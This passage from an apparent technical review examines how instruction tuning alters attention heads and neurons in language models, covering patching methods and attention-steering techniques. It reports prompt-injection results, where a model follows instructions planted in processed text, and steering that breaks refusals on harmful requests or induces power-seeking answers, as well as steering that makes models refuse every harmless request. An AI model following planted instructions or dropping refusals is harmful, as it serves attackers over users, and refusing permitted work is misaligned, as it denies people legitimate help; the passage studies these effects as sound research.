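
averaged over prompts, where *F* measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with the instruction. A head that produces the same output in both models scores zero, however important it is. In weight patching, a head whose weights didn't change also scores zero.

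If the ten critical heads come from either ranking, a head that read the instruction equally well before and after tuning could not have been included. The selected heads would then be ones that convey more about the instruction after tuning, and an obvious way to do that is to read it more. In that case, the gap in attention shows how these heads changed, but it can't show whether such a change is typical. The base model may have had other heads that gave the instruction just as much attention.

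A fairer test would also start from the base model. Base models follow some instructions, so one could find the heads that matter most when they succeed and measure how tuning changes those heads' attention to the instruction. If their attention also rises, tuning has strengthened heads that the base model already used to follow instructions. If it falls while the attention of Sun and colleagues' heads rises, the tuned model relies on different heads, which would be evidence of rewiring. The sycophancy study described earlier ranked heads separately in each model, so this comparison is feasible. A simpler check, which avoids selecting heads, would be to plot the attention that all 672 heads give to the instruction in both models.

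Comparing the matched heads with random heads in the base model would also help show whether tuning strengthened an existing preference for the instruction or created a new one. A new preference would still count as reweighting under the definition used for the borderline case, as long as the heads write the same thing as before, but it would be a much larger change in how they select tokens.

### Less attention to repeated words

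*Automatic or Controlled?* found one case in which attention to useful material in a prompt fell after tuning, rather than rising along with attention to the instruction. This suggests that tuning does not simply make heads attend more to whatever is relevant. The study asked 15 base and instruct models to classify words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 words appeared four times, separated by 1 to 15 other words, so by the second appearance the prompt already contained the earlier answer.

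The researchers measured attention from the final token of the prompt to the earlier occurrences of the word, averaged over the heads in each layer. They divided this by the attention those occurrences would get if it were spread evenly over the prompt. This ratio was consistently above 1 in base models and varied more in instruct models. In the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, it fell steadily as model size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the largest ones, earlier occurrences received less attention than an even spread would give them.

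Behavior changed in a similar way. From the first presentation to the fourth, the log probability of the correct answer relative to that of the other answer rose by 5.32 in the 14-billion-parameter base model. In the instruct version, it fell by 4.14, so repetition made the correct answer less likely.

The study also links attention to behavior. In base models, words whose earlier occurrences received more attention benefited more from repetition. In instruct models, the correlations were weak, below 0.12. The researchers then switched off the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the benefit:

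| Model | Benefit of repetition | Ten selected heads off | Ten random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| LLaMA3-8B, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the effect in the base models. The result for the instruct models is harder to interpret, because the heads were ranked by how well their attention predicts the benefit. If attention hardly predicts the benefit in the instruct models, the selected heads may be little better than random ones, and switching them off would do little whatever the actual mechanism is. Switching off the base model's ten heads in the instruct model would show more directly whether those heads lost their role.

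Attention weights add up to 1, so any attention that earlier words lose must go to other tokens. It might go to the instruction to classify the words, the first token or the tokens of the chat template, but the study doesn't measure where it goes. The decline is therefore compatible with a shift towards instructions. However, it rules out the simple explanation that tuning makes heads attend more to all the relevant parts of a prompt.

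An attention sink also makes it easy for the ratio to fall below 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens where the earlier occurrences occupy two, an even spread would give them 1% of the attention. If the first token takes 76% and the other 199 share the rest equally, the two occurrences get about 0.24%, for a ratio of 0.24, even though the head has no tendency to avoid repeated words. The paper's procedure doesn't exclude the first token, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that a model suppresses attention to earlier words. For the same reason, the high ratios in base models understate how strongly their heads favor earlier occurrences.

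In this study, the instruct models received their prompts inside a chat template and the base models did not, which complicates any comparison between the two. The template probably doesn't explain the trend within the Qwen2.5 instruct models, because all of them received templated prompts. A first-token sink that strengthens with model size could explain it, and measuring the ratio without the first token would test this.

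### Competing instructions

A prompt can contain several instructions when the model should follow only one. For example, an email that a user asks the model to summarize may include the sentence "Forward this to your whole team." If tuning only made heads attend more to words like "translate" and "forward", it would increase attention to the wrong instruction as well as the right one.

Attackers can exploit this weakness by hiding instructions in documents that a model reads. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Granite model tuned in the ordinary way with a chat template. On a benchmark that plants instructions in the text to be processed, the model followed the planted instruction in 96.3% of cases. They also trained a version on prompts in which special tokens mark every instruction and every piece of data,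 and a separate block names the instruction to carry out. That version followed the planted instruction in 0.02% of cases.

These are results about behavior, and a model could give a planted instruction little attention and still follow it. To look inside the model, Shbita and colleagues define a measure called the instruction focus ratio:

$$\text{IFR}=\frac{A(\text{target instruction})}{A(\text{target instruction})+A(\text{distractor instructions})}$$

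Here *A* is the total attention that a set of tokens receives in a layer from the last token the model generates. The measure compares instructions with other instructions. This suits the question better than comparing instructions with other text, because a head that simply attends to imperative verbs would score no better than chance.

The chance level depends on the number and length of the distractors in the prompt. With one distractor of the same length as the target, an even split gives 50%. Shbita and colleagues train with up to three distractors, and with three of that length an even split gives 25%. A score of 40% would therefore mean a preference for the wrong instruction when there is one distractor, but for the right one when there are three. An average over prompts with different numbers of distractors is hard to interpret without the corresponding chance level.

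The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention the instructions get in total. A layer scores 60% whether it gives 6% of its attention to the target and 4% to the distractor, or 0.6% and 0.4%. A second measure, called leakage, addresses this by dividing the attention to all distracting instructions and data by the attention to every labeled part of the prompt, including the special tokens.

But leakage can fall just because the special tokens attract attention. Suppose distractors receive 20% of the attention in an ordinary prompt. If special tokens then take 40% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the distractors receive 12%, although the relative attention to the right and wrong instructions is unchanged. When two models use different prompt formats, looking at both measures is safer than looking at leakage alone.

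Measuring from the last generated token also has a drawback, because the model has already written its response by then. It may have attended to the instruction at the beginning and relied on its own words after that. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, measured attention only while the models read a sentence and predicted the next token. Neither approach tracks how attention to the instruction changes during a response.

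### What else can raise attention to an instruction

A change in the attention sink can raise an instruction word's share of attention even when the word's own score stays the same. In the earlier example, the first token's score fell and the share of "Translate" rose from 10% to 34%. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining shares. "Translate" then has 42% of the remaining attention both before and after the first token's score falls. If the score of "Translate" itself had risen from 1 to 2.5, its rescaled share would have risen from 42% to 77%.

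Rescaling attention to exclude the first token can make a nearly inactive head look strongly focused on the instruction. If a head gives 99% of its attention to the first token and 0.6% to the instruction, rescaling raises the instruction's share to 60%, even though the head writes almost nothing. Rescaling also hides the increase in a head's activity when it attends less to the first token. Reporting the shares with and without the first token would show whether a head has changed how it divides its attention among the other tokens, how active it is, or both.

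The effect of position is harder to separate from the effect of content. Gao and colleagues tested how well a model's attention is explained by three fixed patterns, which are attention to the first word of the sentence, the previous word, and the current word. In the deeper layers, these patterns explained more of the attention in the tuned models than in LLaMA. If tuning strengthens attention to the beginning, an instruction at the start of a prompt would get more attention regardless of its content.

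Comparing critical heads with random ones doesn't rule out the possibility that the critical heads attend to the instruction because of its position, since a head can specialize in a position as well as in a kind of word. One way to check is to move the instruction to the end of the prompt, and another is to replace it with a statement of the same length. A head that responds to the instruction itself should still attend to it after the move, and should attend less to the statement that replaces it.

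Prompt length also affects the numbers. An instruction of six tokens gets 10% of evenly spread attention in a prompt of 60 tokens, but only 1% in a prompt of 600. Dividing by the even share corrects for this only if attention spreads more thinly as the prompt grows. A head that gives the instruction 10% of its attention in both prompts would score 1 in the short prompt and 10 in the long one.

This problem disappears when both models read the same prompts, because any correction for length then applies equally to both. Sun and colleagues give the two models the same input in their patching experiments. If they also did so for the attention comparison, length can't explain the gap between the instruct model's heads and the matched heads in the base model.

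Chat templates can distort the measurement. Their tokens compete for attention, which lowers the share left for the instruction. The model may also store information at these tokens. If a head in an early layer copies the meaning of "translate" into the token that ends the user's message, later heads can get it from there without attending to the word itself. Attention to the instruction would then fall in the later layers, even if the instruct model depended on the instruction more than the base model did. Measuring attention to the template's tokens separately would reveal this shift, but showing that those tokens carry the instruction requires intervening on them.

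## Whether more attention to the instruction improves compliance

A model that attends more to the word "translate" after tuning may also translate more reliably, but both changes could be separate effects of the same training. Attention steering can test whether the attention matters by increasing how much heads attend to chosen tokens while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. If the model then follows instructions more often, the added attention caused the improvement.

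### How steering works

The simplest form adds a bonus *b* to the score of every instruction token before the softmax. If the instruction had a share *s* of a head's attention, its new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^b}{s\,e^b + 1 - s}$$

With *s* = 0.10 and $e^b$ = 5, the instruction's share rises from 10% to 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, and the share of the rest of the prompt falls from 90% to about 64%. Within each group, the tokens keep the same proportions relative to one another. In the earlier example, the rise of 1.5 in the score of "Translate" was a bonus of this kind, with $e^b$ at about 4.5.

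Three methods apply this idea with different bonuses and in different heads. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies the attention on everything outside the instruction by 0.01 and then rescales the total to 1. Multiplying the attention on the instruction by 100 before rescaling would have the same effect. PASTA does this only in selected heads. To find them, the researchers steer one head at a time, rank the heads by how well the model then performs on each of several sample tasks, and keep those near the top for every task.

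*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which checks every head but adjusts only those that give the instruction less than a target share of attention, set at 10%. It multiplies the instruction's attention weight by the target divided by the current share. Renormalizing the weights then leaves the share slightly below the target, so a head at 2% rises to 9.3%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same fixed bonus to the instruction's attention scores in every head of every layer.

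| Share before steering | PASTA, in a selected head | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, $e^b$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% | 36% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 77% |

SpotLight has its largest effect on heads that put little attention on the instruction, and it doesn't change heads that already attend to it. InstABoost hardly affects the low-attention heads, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues see no need to select which heads to boost.

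### Gains in instruct models

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. In each of the 15 tasks, the models had to express one of six emotions, answer as if seeking power or wealth, comply with harmful requests, avoid toxic language, or answer questions correctly. The researchers chose $e^b$, up to 20, for each task using a separate set of prompts. The table gives the success rates for Llama.

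| Task type | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction with InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Power or wealth seeking | 16.0% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Harmful requests | 0.6% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Question answering | 59.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 5.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

The emotion tasks improved most where the plain instruction had often failed. Success at expressing fear rose from 50% to 92%, while disgust stayed at 98%. Question answering didn't improve, which makes sense because the instruction is only to answer correctly, and attending to it doesn't supply a missing fact. The drop on toxic language was two prompts out of 100, well within the margin of error. Gemma's results were less consistent. In open-ended answers, its success at seeking wealth rose from 38% to 84%, but its success at seeking power went from 36% to 34%, although the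 two instructions differ by one word.

The striking result for harmful requests is weak evidence of compliance. The instruction was to begin with "Sure," and answer even if the response might be harmful, and a second model, Llama Guard, classified the output as harmful or not. In the paper's example of a request to explain how to hack a bank, the steered model only states that it is a malicious actor who wants to do so. Llama Guard may count such statements as harmful even though they don't carry out the request. A baseline labeled "Random", apparently a random vector added to the model's internal state, scored 82.5% on the same tasks. If that is what the label means, a disturbance unrelated to the instruction can break down refusals.

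Venkateswaran and Contractor provide broader evidence from seven instruct models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions that Sun and colleagues used, SpotLight raised the share of prompts with every instruction followed by 5 to 11 percentage points, for example from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5 72B. Over five-turn conversations, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it. This is consistent with instructions losing attention as a conversation gets longer. SpotLight helped most with structural requirements, such as output formats, and didn't help with general ones, such as being supportive.

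### When the bonus is too large

Attention that goes to the instruction comes from the rest of the prompt, which usually contains the material the model has to work on. Guardieiro and colleagues analyze this tradeoff in a simplified model where each step applies a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from the other text. If *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply, their weights are

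$$\text{each instruction rule: } \frac{e^b}{m e^b + k} \qquad \text{each other rule: } \frac{1}{m e^b + k}$$

With one instruction rule and four others, each rule has a weight of 20% before steering. At $e^b$ = 5, the instruction rule's weight rises to 56% and the others fall to 11% each. At $e^b$ = 20, the instruction rule has 83% and the others 4% each. Text that conflicts with the instruction then has to be much stronger to override it, but text that the answer depends on loses just as much weight, and its rules stop taking effect below a certain weight.

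SpotLight shows this failure. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama to answer as if it felt sad and asked it to define art. With a target of 20%, the model gave a gloomy definition. With a target of 40%, it described its sadness and never mentioned art. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer at $e^b$ = 19, although its fluency score, on a scale of 0 to 2, fell to 1 from 2 at $e^b$ = 3. But InstABoost can fail this way too. When told to be angry and asked which country is the Land of the Rising Sun, the unsteered model shouted that it was Japan, while the printed part of InstABoost's response contains only shouting and no answer.

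SpotLight may lose relevance sooner because it changes heads that had little to do with the instruction. With a target of 40%, it raises the instruction's share of attention to at least 29% in every such head. Some of these heads were attending to the question. Others attended mostly to the first token and had almost no output, and steering increases that output. The total attention on the instruction seems a less likely explanation, because a 40% target leaves at least 60% for other tokens in any head that SpotLight changes, while $e^b$ = 19 leaves only 32% in a head that started at 10%.

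PASTA can go wrong in a similar way. Venkateswaran and Contractor used it to emphasize an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then also refused every harmless request in the test.

### Steering a base model

Most of these gains come from models that had already been instruction-tuned. They show that such models sometimes pay too little attention to an instruction, but not that instruction tuning works by increasing that attention. Guardieiro and colleagues call the unsteered instruct model the "base model", which makes their results easy to misread. A stronger test is to steer a model without instruction tuning. If it then follows instructions, its pretrained weights must already have contained the necessary abilities.

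Zhang and colleagues did this in the original PASTA experiments with LLaMA-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In two of the four tasks, the emphasized text was an instruction at the end of a short biography. One instruction was to give the person's occupation in JSON, and the other was to replace "she" and "he" with "they". The heads were selected either with or without examples from the tested task.

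| Model and measure | No steering | Heads selected without the task | Heads selected with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, valid JSON | 60.0% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, correct occupation in JSON | 54.9% | 49.1% | 85.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, pronouns replaced | 71.8% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-J, valid JSON | 28.8% | 46.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-J, correct occupation in JSON | 25.1% | 34.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-J, pronouns replaced | 39.9% | 91.6% | 93.0% |

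The middle column is the fairer test, because selecting heads with 1,000 labeled examples of a task is a mild form of training for it. Even there, both models produced valid JSON and replaced pronouns much more often than without steering. The heads' weights stayed the same, so each head transformed the vectors it received in the same way and only combined the results in different proportions. Reweighting attention can therefore be enough for some gains in instruction following.

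Steering sometimes improved the format of the output but made the content less accurate. With heads selected for the task, GPT-J produced valid JSON in 91.5% of cases but gave the correct occupation in only 18.6%. Without steering, it rarely produced valid JSON, but when it did, the occupation was usually right. PASTA reduces attention to everything outside the instruction, including the biography, so GPT-J may have picked up the required format but lost information about the person it was describing.

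Marking the instruction with asterisks lowered LLaMA's rate of valid JSON from 60.0% to 18.6%. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the rate to 84.9%, close to the effect of steering, so changing the heads' attention by hand is not the only way to make a base model produce valid JSON more often.

PASTA did far less for instruct models. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests on IFEval, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose or fell by at most 3 percentage points with PASTA. Tuning may have already done much of what PASTA does, but IFEval is also a different and more varied test, so the comparison can't confirm this.

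Steering also gives the model help that tuning does not, because the researcher marks which tokens are the instruction, whereas a tuned model has to find them itself. The value of this marking is clearest in HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used SpotLight to emphasize the supporting facts, accuracy rose by an average of 10%, but finding those facts is part of the task. Similarly, a base model that follows a marked instruction may still be unable to distinguish an instruction from a sentence in the text it should process.

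To learn more about tuning, one could run the base model with the attention weights recorded from the instruct model on the same prompt, and see how much of the tuned behavior appears. One could also steer the instruct model to attend less to the instruction. If tuning raised the score of "Translate" by 1.5, subtracting 1.5 would bring the attention on that word back from 34% to 10%. If the model then stopped translating, translation would depend on the extra attention. If it kept translating, tuning must also have given it another way to use the instruction.

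### Attention and influence

Even where steering works, the attention a token receives can be a poor measure of its influence. What a head writes from token *j* has the length

$$a_j\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j\rVert$$

so the attention weight is only one of two factors. Suppose one head gives the instruction 40% of its attention, and its value-output weights turn the instruction's vector into one of length 0.05. Another head gives it 10%, with a length of 1. The second head writes five times as much from the instruction (0.10 against 0.02), although it attends to it a quarter as much. The attention sink is an extreme case.

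This matters for any claim about tuning that rests on attention alone. Tuning could double the length in the second head but leave its attention at 10%, and the head would then write twice as much from the instruction. A rise in attention could also have almost no effect if the head writes little from those tokens or if later layers don't use what it writes. The repetition study described earlier found that attention hardly predicted behavior in instruct models.

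The steering results show that raising attention can change behavior, but they don't resolve this problem, because most heads may contribute nothing to the effect. Zhang and colleagues got their best results for LLaMA-7B by steering 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads, and steering all of them did worse. One therefore can't infer much from the total attention on an instruction without knowing which heads it comes from.

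### Robot models that follow instructions

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether attention tracks success in world action models, which predict both video and a robot's movements. Their attention differs from a language model's because patches of the camera image attend to the words of the instruction, and the words don't compete with the image for attention. But these models have a similar problem with instructions. They tend to ignore a new request and repeat what they did in training.

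The researchers trained the OpenWAM model on pairs of tasks that begin with the same image and differ only in the instruction, such as "Grasp and lift the white shoe" and the same request for the brown shoe. Its success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%. They then measured attention to the words that distinguish the two instructions, in this example "white" and "brown".

Total attention to the distinguishing words didn't change consistently. It didn't change significantly after 10,000 training steps, and it was about 21% lower after 50,000 steps on a larger set of tasks. A different training method, which taught the model to locate the named object in the image, raised it by 17%. In every comparison, however, attention became more selective. Patches of the named object attended more to the distinguishing words than patches of the other object did, and this difference grew from about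 1% to 7% after 10,000 steps of training on the paired tasks, and from 3% to 27% with the other method.

Neither measure predicted which instructions the robot would carry out. The correlation with success was close to zero for both total attention (−0.010) and selectivity (−0.021). There were only 48 observations, 24 instructions in each of two versions of the model, and the 95% intervals run from about −0.3 to 0.3, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Both measures also average over many heads and layers, which could hide a few that matter. Ji and colleagues say they didn't steer attention in this test and don't claim that reallocating it would be ineffective.

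They did intervene on the vectors of the image patches. By comparing the same scene under two instructions, they isolated the part of the vectors that marks the named object. Amplifying this part without further training raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. The model already contained the instruction's signal, but a habit from earlier training outweighed it. Teaching the model to locate the named object made the signal about four times as strong and barely changed its direction (a cosine similarity of 0.90). This resembles reweighting, but the signal grew at the image patches, while total attention to the instruction rose by only 17%.

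## Whether the change lies in the heads or in earlier layers

Steering sets a head's attention directly, so it can't show whether tuning raises that attention by changing the head's own weights or by changing the vectors that reach it. Sun and colleagues designed weight patching to distinguish these causes. They applied it to the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, and they report the smallest pair in the most detail.

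### How weight patching works

The method requires a measure of whether an instruction has taken effect inside the model. Generated text is too coarse for this, because copying a single neuron will rarely change whether a whole response follows a rule such as "use only capital letters". Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a direction in the residual stream that appears when a prompt contains the instruction.

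For each task, they took more than 400 examples in two versions, one with the instruction and one without it. They ran the instruct model on both and averaged the difference between the two residual stream vectors at a fixed token position. In layer *l*, this gives

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z_l(\text{prompt}_i \text{ with instruction}) - z_l(\text{prompt}_i \text{ without})\right]$$

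What the two versions share cancels out, leaving the effect of the instruction. Each layer has its own direction, so the researchers added each direction to the base model at its layer and kept the one that most improved compliance. The best direction came from layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest.

With *v* as the chosen direction and *z* as the model's vector at that layer, the measure for a model *M* on a prompt *x* is the similarity between the two:

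$$F(M,x)=\text{sim}\big(z(x \mid M),\, v\big)$$

The researchers then copied the tuned weights of one component *c* into the base model, ran it on prompts that contain the instruction, and calculated how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

$$E_w(c)=\text{mean over } x \text{ of } \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s tuned weights},x)-F(\text{base},x)}{F(\text{instruct},x)-F(\text{base},x)}$$

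The activation patching score introduced earlier, $E_a$, has the same form but is measured by copying the component's output instead of its weights.

Suppose the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.60 in the instruct model. Copying a head's output raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, so $E_a$ is 0.5. Copying the head's weights raises it only to 0.22, so $E_w$ is 0.05. The head's output accounts for half of the difference between the models, but the copied weights explain only a tenth of that contribution. The rest of the contribution comes from the head's inputs or from weights that the test didn't copy.

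For a feed-forward neuron, the test copies all the weights. The gate and up weights together determine how strongly the neuron activates, and the down weights determine what it writes. For an attention head, the test copies only the query and output weights.

### Adding the direction to the base model

The step that selects the layer is also an experiment in its own right. Sun and colleagues added enough of the direction to each prompt's vector to bring it up to the average strength in the instruct model, and measured the share of the accuracy gap that this closed:

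$$R=\frac{A_{\text{base with direction}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{instruct}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

In all six tasks tested, adding the direction recovered part of the behavior, with clear peaks in the middle to late layers. The test changed no weights, so the later layers of the base model must already be able to turn the signal into text that follows the instruction. This favors reweighting, because tuning would mainly have to make the model produce the signal more reliably.

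However, the direction may encode something more specific than the presence of an instruction. When the task is to put the response in quotation marks, the words closest to the direction in layer 15 of the smallest model include "enclosing", "surrounding" and "bracket", and in layer 20 they include "quote" and "quotation". Adding this direction may push the model towards quotation marks while bypassing the process that normally interprets the request. The directions for some other tasks don't correspond to recognizable words, so this explanation may not apply to all six tasks.

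### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked middle-layer heads and nearby neurons highest. Weight patching ranked early-layer neurons higher, and the two lists had little in common.

Sun and colleagues then tested the top components on the model's actual responses. Switching off a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged compliance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Switching off the early neurons did even more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. These effects varied in size across the six tasks, but the contrast between heads and neurons remained.

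One would expect this if tuning left the heads mostly unchanged but altered their inputs. A head that passes on the instruction is necessary in the instruct model but has little to pass on in the base model.

The comparison gives neurons an advantage, though. In some of the tests, the researchers restored the same percentage of heads and neurons, between 1% and 5%. These percentages correspond to very different numbers of weights:

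| Llama-3.2-3B | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the model | 672 | 229,376 |
| Weights copied for each | 786,432 | 9,216 |
| Weights copied at 5% | about 26 million | about 106 million |

Restoring a given percentage of neurons restores over four times as many tuned weights as restoring the same percentage of heads. Unless the neurons also recover at least four times as much of the behavior, the heads recover as much or more per weight. Restoring equal numbers of weights would be a fairer comparison.

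When Sun and colleagues ranked neurons by gate weights alone or up weights alone, they recovered much of the ranking given by the full set of weights. Ranking by down weights alone did much worse. Restoring the gate and up weights together worked best. Tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly when these neurons activate and how strongly, rather than what they write. By the standard applied to heads earlier, this is closer to reweighting than to rewiring.

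Neurons after the chosen layer can't affect the similarity measured at that layer, so Sun and colleagues scored them by how close they brought the base model's next-token predictions to those of the instruct model. Switching these neurons off quickly destroyed compliance, and restoring them recovered much of it, so the change isn't confined to the early layers.

It is also surprising that late neurons can restore the behavior while the early layers keep their base weights. Either the base model already supplies a signal these neurons can use, or the tuned neurons make capital letters more likely whether or not the prompt contains the instruction. Restoring the tuned neurons and testing the model on prompts without the instruction would show which explanation is right.

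### Links between the neurons and the heads

Sun and colleagues tested whether the early neurons supply the heads' input by tracing the signal back from the heads. They took the top 20 heads by activation patching and, for each one, found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes most affected the input it needs. They then compared these neurons with the ones that weight patching had identified directly. Averaged over the heads and tasks, the overlap was 35% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 34% in the 8-billion and 37% in the 13-billion. In the smallest model, it ranged from 25% for avoiding commas to 51% for capital letters.

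This overlap is far above chance, since 200 neurons are less than 0.1% of the neurons in the model. But the two lists aren't independent. The direct ranking of neurons relies mostly on an estimate that multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the similarity *F*. Tracing multiplies the same weight changes by a gradient that leads to the same target through the head's input. A neuron that influences the target mainly through that head will therefore tend to score highly on both. The overlap suggests that a good part of the neurons' estimated effect reaches the target through these heads, but it is weaker as a second confirmation that the neurons matter.

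Two other observations fit the same account but are weaker evidence for it. Feed-forward weights, especially the gate weights, changed more than attention weights during tuning, though a large change need not affect behavior. Sun and colleagues also used component scores to merge a model tuned on instructions with one tuned on code, taking more of each component from the model in which it scored higher. The merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, against 40.3% for a plain average of the two models. But the plain average also beat the instruction model, which scored 35.5%, so merging evidently helps even without finding the right components.

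*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the internal vectors of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. On web text, the two versions were similar at corresponding depths. On prompts from an instruction-following test, they were much less similar in the later layers. This appears to conflict with the view that tuning's effects begin in the early layers, since one might then expect those layers to differ too.

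Instruction tuning may change the early layers by an amount too small to stand out. If a vector gains a perpendicular component a tenth as long as itself, its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.995. Early layers could carry the new signal in this way and look nearly unchanged, while later layers amplify it. The paper also raises the possibility that the developers trained only the later layers of Gemma, in which case the change in this model couldn't start in the early layers.

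### What weight patching can miss

Leaving out the key and value weights is the most serious gap in testing what heads attend to. In the earlier example, the score of "Translate" rose from 1 to 2.5. Suppose tuning caused this by multiplying the contributions of the query and key weights by 1.58 each. Copying only the query weights would then raise the score to 1.58, recovering 39% of the rise. If tuning changed only the key weights, copying the query weights would recover none of the rise, even though the entire change lies in the head.

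Copying only some of a head's tuned weights can do harm. Tuning might rotate the head's queries and keys by the same angle, which leaves every attention score unchanged. If the angle is 30 degrees, combining the tuned queries with the old keys reduces the score of a perfectly aligned query and key to 87% of its former value. The same mismatch can arise between the value and output weights. It is probably small, since tuning changes most weights only slightly. It doesn't arise for neurons, because the test copies each neuron whole.

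One could instead copy a whole group of heads together with the key and value weights they share. A group has three heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-2-13B has separate key and value weights for every head, so one could test complete heads individually.

Another limit is that the copied weights operate on the base model's inputs. In the first section's example, the change in the head accounted for a smaller share of the rise with those inputs than with the instruct model's inputs. The opposite experiment, which restores one component's base weights in the instruct model, would give the larger share.

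Scoring components one at a time can also miss those that work as a group. Sun and colleagues found that no early neuron accounted for compliance alone, but switching off a fairly small set of them could make it collapse abruptly. If a signal has to pass a threshold, copying one of ten necessary neurons may have no effect, and all ten would then get low scores. The two-layer patches described earlier suggest that the same could be true of heads.

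The gradient estimate makes this worse, because it assumes that the effect of a change grows in proportion to its size. Sun and colleagues use it because it takes less than half a minute, while exact patching of every neuron would have taken about 25 hours on the smallest model and 20 days on the largest. For the top 1,000 neurons, the estimate agreed with exact patching on 80% in the smallest model but only 53% and 49% in the larger two. The paper's supplement describes this comparison as covering ten feed-forward layers instead of 1,000 neurons, so it is unclear what these percentages measure. For heads, where exact patching takes little compute, the two methods agreed on about two thirds of the top 20.

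The choice of tasks limits how far the results generalize. The researchers kept six tasks from IFEval: using no commas, adding a title, dividing the response into sections, highlighting sections, using quotation marks and writing in capital letters. They dropped the others because the directions were too weak for a reliable analysis. All six restrict the form of a response and don't specify an operation on a text, such as translating or summarizing it. Selecting tasks with a strong direction may also favor instructions that the model handles through one compact signal, while others could depend on more scattered changes.

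Even the six tasks had few of their top heads and neurons in common. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one task, recovery was usually strongest on that task. The tasks share only the general arrangement, in which neurons are the sources and heads are the intermediaries.

### Can the changed verb pairs also be real?

This arrangement is compatible with the 2023 finding that low-layer heads gained associations with instruction verbs. Wu and colleagues looked at how the query-key weights had changed, while weight patching tests how much a change contributes to a particular behavior. Heads could gain associations with "write" and "classify" during tuning and still contribute little when a model avoids commas.

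The heads could also matter through their key weights without showing up in Sun and colleagues' results, because weight patching leaves those weights out. A word's place on the key side of a pair list depends on the key weights, which help determine how strongly other words attend to "translate". Both studies still point to early layers, since the verb result was significant only in the lowest quarter of the layers and the neurons that weight patching favors are also early.

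Weight patching can't be used to tell whether the altered pairs come from the heads or from the word embeddings, because it covers only heads and neurons. It would miss a change in the embedding of "translate", for example.

One could test whether the verb pairs have any effect by copying all the attention weights of the lowest eight layers, including keys and values, from Mistral-Instruct into Mistral. If compliance improved, the heads' own changes would be part of the cause; otherwise, the new pairs would look more like a byproduct of tuning. For now, the evidence better supports the early neurons as the source of the change for format instructions, and how much the heads' own weights contribute is uncertain.

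### Copying only the attention pattern

Another method separates what a head reads from what it writes. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The correct continuation is the name that has appeared only once, here Rebecca. They measured performance as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Three passes over 6,360 training sentences raised this difference from about 3.6 to 11.6.

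Cross-model pattern patching replaced the attention weights of one head in the original model with those of the same head in the fine-tuned model, leaving everything else unchanged, including the value-output weights. With the new pattern, each head that already took part in the task performed the same function more strongly. Changing what the heads attended to was therefore enough to produce part of the improvement, without any change in how they transform that information.

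This doesn't identify the cause of the new pattern, because the pattern reflects both the head's query-key weights and its inputs. The three kinds of patching transfer different things:

| What the test copies | Changed inputs | Changed query-key weights | Changed value-output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | yes, as they affect reading | yes | no |
| Head's output | yes | yes | yes |
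| Weights, as in Sun and colleagues | no | query only | output only |

Combining these experiments would be more informative than using any one alone. If a head's tuned attention pattern improves compliance but its tuned query and key weights don't, the improvement comes from changes in the head's inputs.

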